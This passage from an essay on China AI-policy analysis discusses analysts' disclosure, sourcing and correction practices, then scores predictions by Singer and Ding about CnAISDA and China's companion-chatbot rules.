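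Still, collaboration could affect what an analyst notices first. Singer and Sheehan (2026) introduced the draft rule on companion chatbots as a move "well beyond the early focus" on controlling internet content. Ding discussed the same draft in ChinAI but focused more on which parts companies would resist, including a demand that training data reflect core socialist values. Both descriptions are accurate. An analyst who writes about a co-author's work or employer should mention the connection in the same piece, because few readers will compare lists of names as Colville did.

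### Practices that could earn trust from both camps

If hawks and cooperation advocates can check an analyst's work, they don't have to trust the analyst's motives. The research groups already take some of the steps needed for such checks.

| Practice | Who follows it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Linking to the source text | CSET, with an archived copy; ChinAI | Most readers will still rely on the English summary |
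| Stating confidence | Singer and colleagues, with words such as "likely" and "unclear" | Readers may take "likely" to mean anything from 55% to 95% |
| Disclaiming institutional positions | Carnegie and CSIS | It costs the institution nothing |
| Publishing corrections | DigiChina invited them in 2017; ChinaTalk has reported a wrong guess | Good examples are hard to find |
| Asking several specialists to read one text | DigiChina's forums | The specialists often know one another |
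| Making dated predictions | Ding; Singer and colleagues | Few come with a probability |

CSET has the best record on sources. Its translation of the chatbot standard names the editor and the translation company and links to an earlier draft. But its headnotes describe the two versions very differently. CSET wrote that the earlier version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, "primarily focuses" on content the Communist Party finds objectionable, a category in which CSET put criticism of the Party's monopoly on power together with pornography, defamation and copyright infringement. The headnote to the final version, on CSET's website, mentions personal data and copyright but not politics, although political risks still come first in the final standard. Hawks would probably quote the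 first headnote, and cooperation advocates the second.

Disclaimers are less useful. Sheehan's proposal ends with a note that Carnegie takes no institutional positions, and Allen told Congress much the same about CSIS. These disclaimers protect colleagues who disagree. But the two directors of Carnegie's China AI Initiative have published nearly the same advice, so readers will reasonably associate it with the group.

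Admitting mistakes probably helps an analyst's reputation. Jordan Schneider expected that ChinaTalk's interview with Amodei wouldn't circulate in China, but ChinaTalk then reported that some WeChat accounts had published full translations, including Amodei's views on export controls. Readers who see a newsletter admit even a minor mistake like this have more reason to believe it the next time.

### Two predictions scored

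In June 2025, Singer and colleagues called the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July an "early litmus test" of CnAISDA's influence in China. They told readers to watch how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier AI safety and whether "concrete commitments" followed.

The result was mixed. At the conference, China announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan that promised safe development, and an official confirmed the government's support for CnAISDA. But the revised company pledge that CnAISDA presented there still set no threshold at which a company would withhold a model. Singer and colleagues had also thought regulatory action might follow Xi's April 2025 remarks. Rules on companion chatbots and ethics reviews did follow, but no known filing includes tests for catastrophic risks.

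The analysts didn't say beforehand what counted as a concrete commitment, which weakened the test because either camp could claim to have won it. But they returned to the subject in October and reported how little CnAISDA had grown, which must have disappointed people who had called its launch a "pivotal moment".

Ding's prediction was easier to check. Early in 2026, he wrote that regulators would weaken the requirement that training data reflect core socialist values, because it would be very hard to enforce. He also expected companies to resist a rule requiring them to get separate consent before training models on users' conversations.

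Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* describes the draft as requiring data in line with "socialist core values and traditional Chinese culture". According to Latham & Watkins's summary, the final version still requires training data to comply with socialist core values, though the summary doesn't mention traditional culture. Ding was therefore wrong about the main requirement. He was closer on consent, since the draft covered all of a user's interaction data, while the final rule requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information. It isn't clear whether companies' objections caused the change.

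Ding based his forecast on the precedent of the 2023 rules on generative AI, which regulators had softened, but they had kept the political requirements then too. Yaqiu Wang's view that political control comes first would have led to a better forecast on this point.

Some forecasts are too vague to score. The day after the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown, Leicht and Singer (2026) discussed Beijing's reaction in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* Singer thought the reaction was probably not permanent and "may well change" as Chinese companies saw more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. That is plausible, but he gave no date, so no event could prove him wrong. He could have given, for example, a 30% chance that a Chinese ministry will publicly support some limit on the pace of AI development by the end of 2027. Hawks and cooperation advocates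 could then check the result even if they disagreed about everything else.
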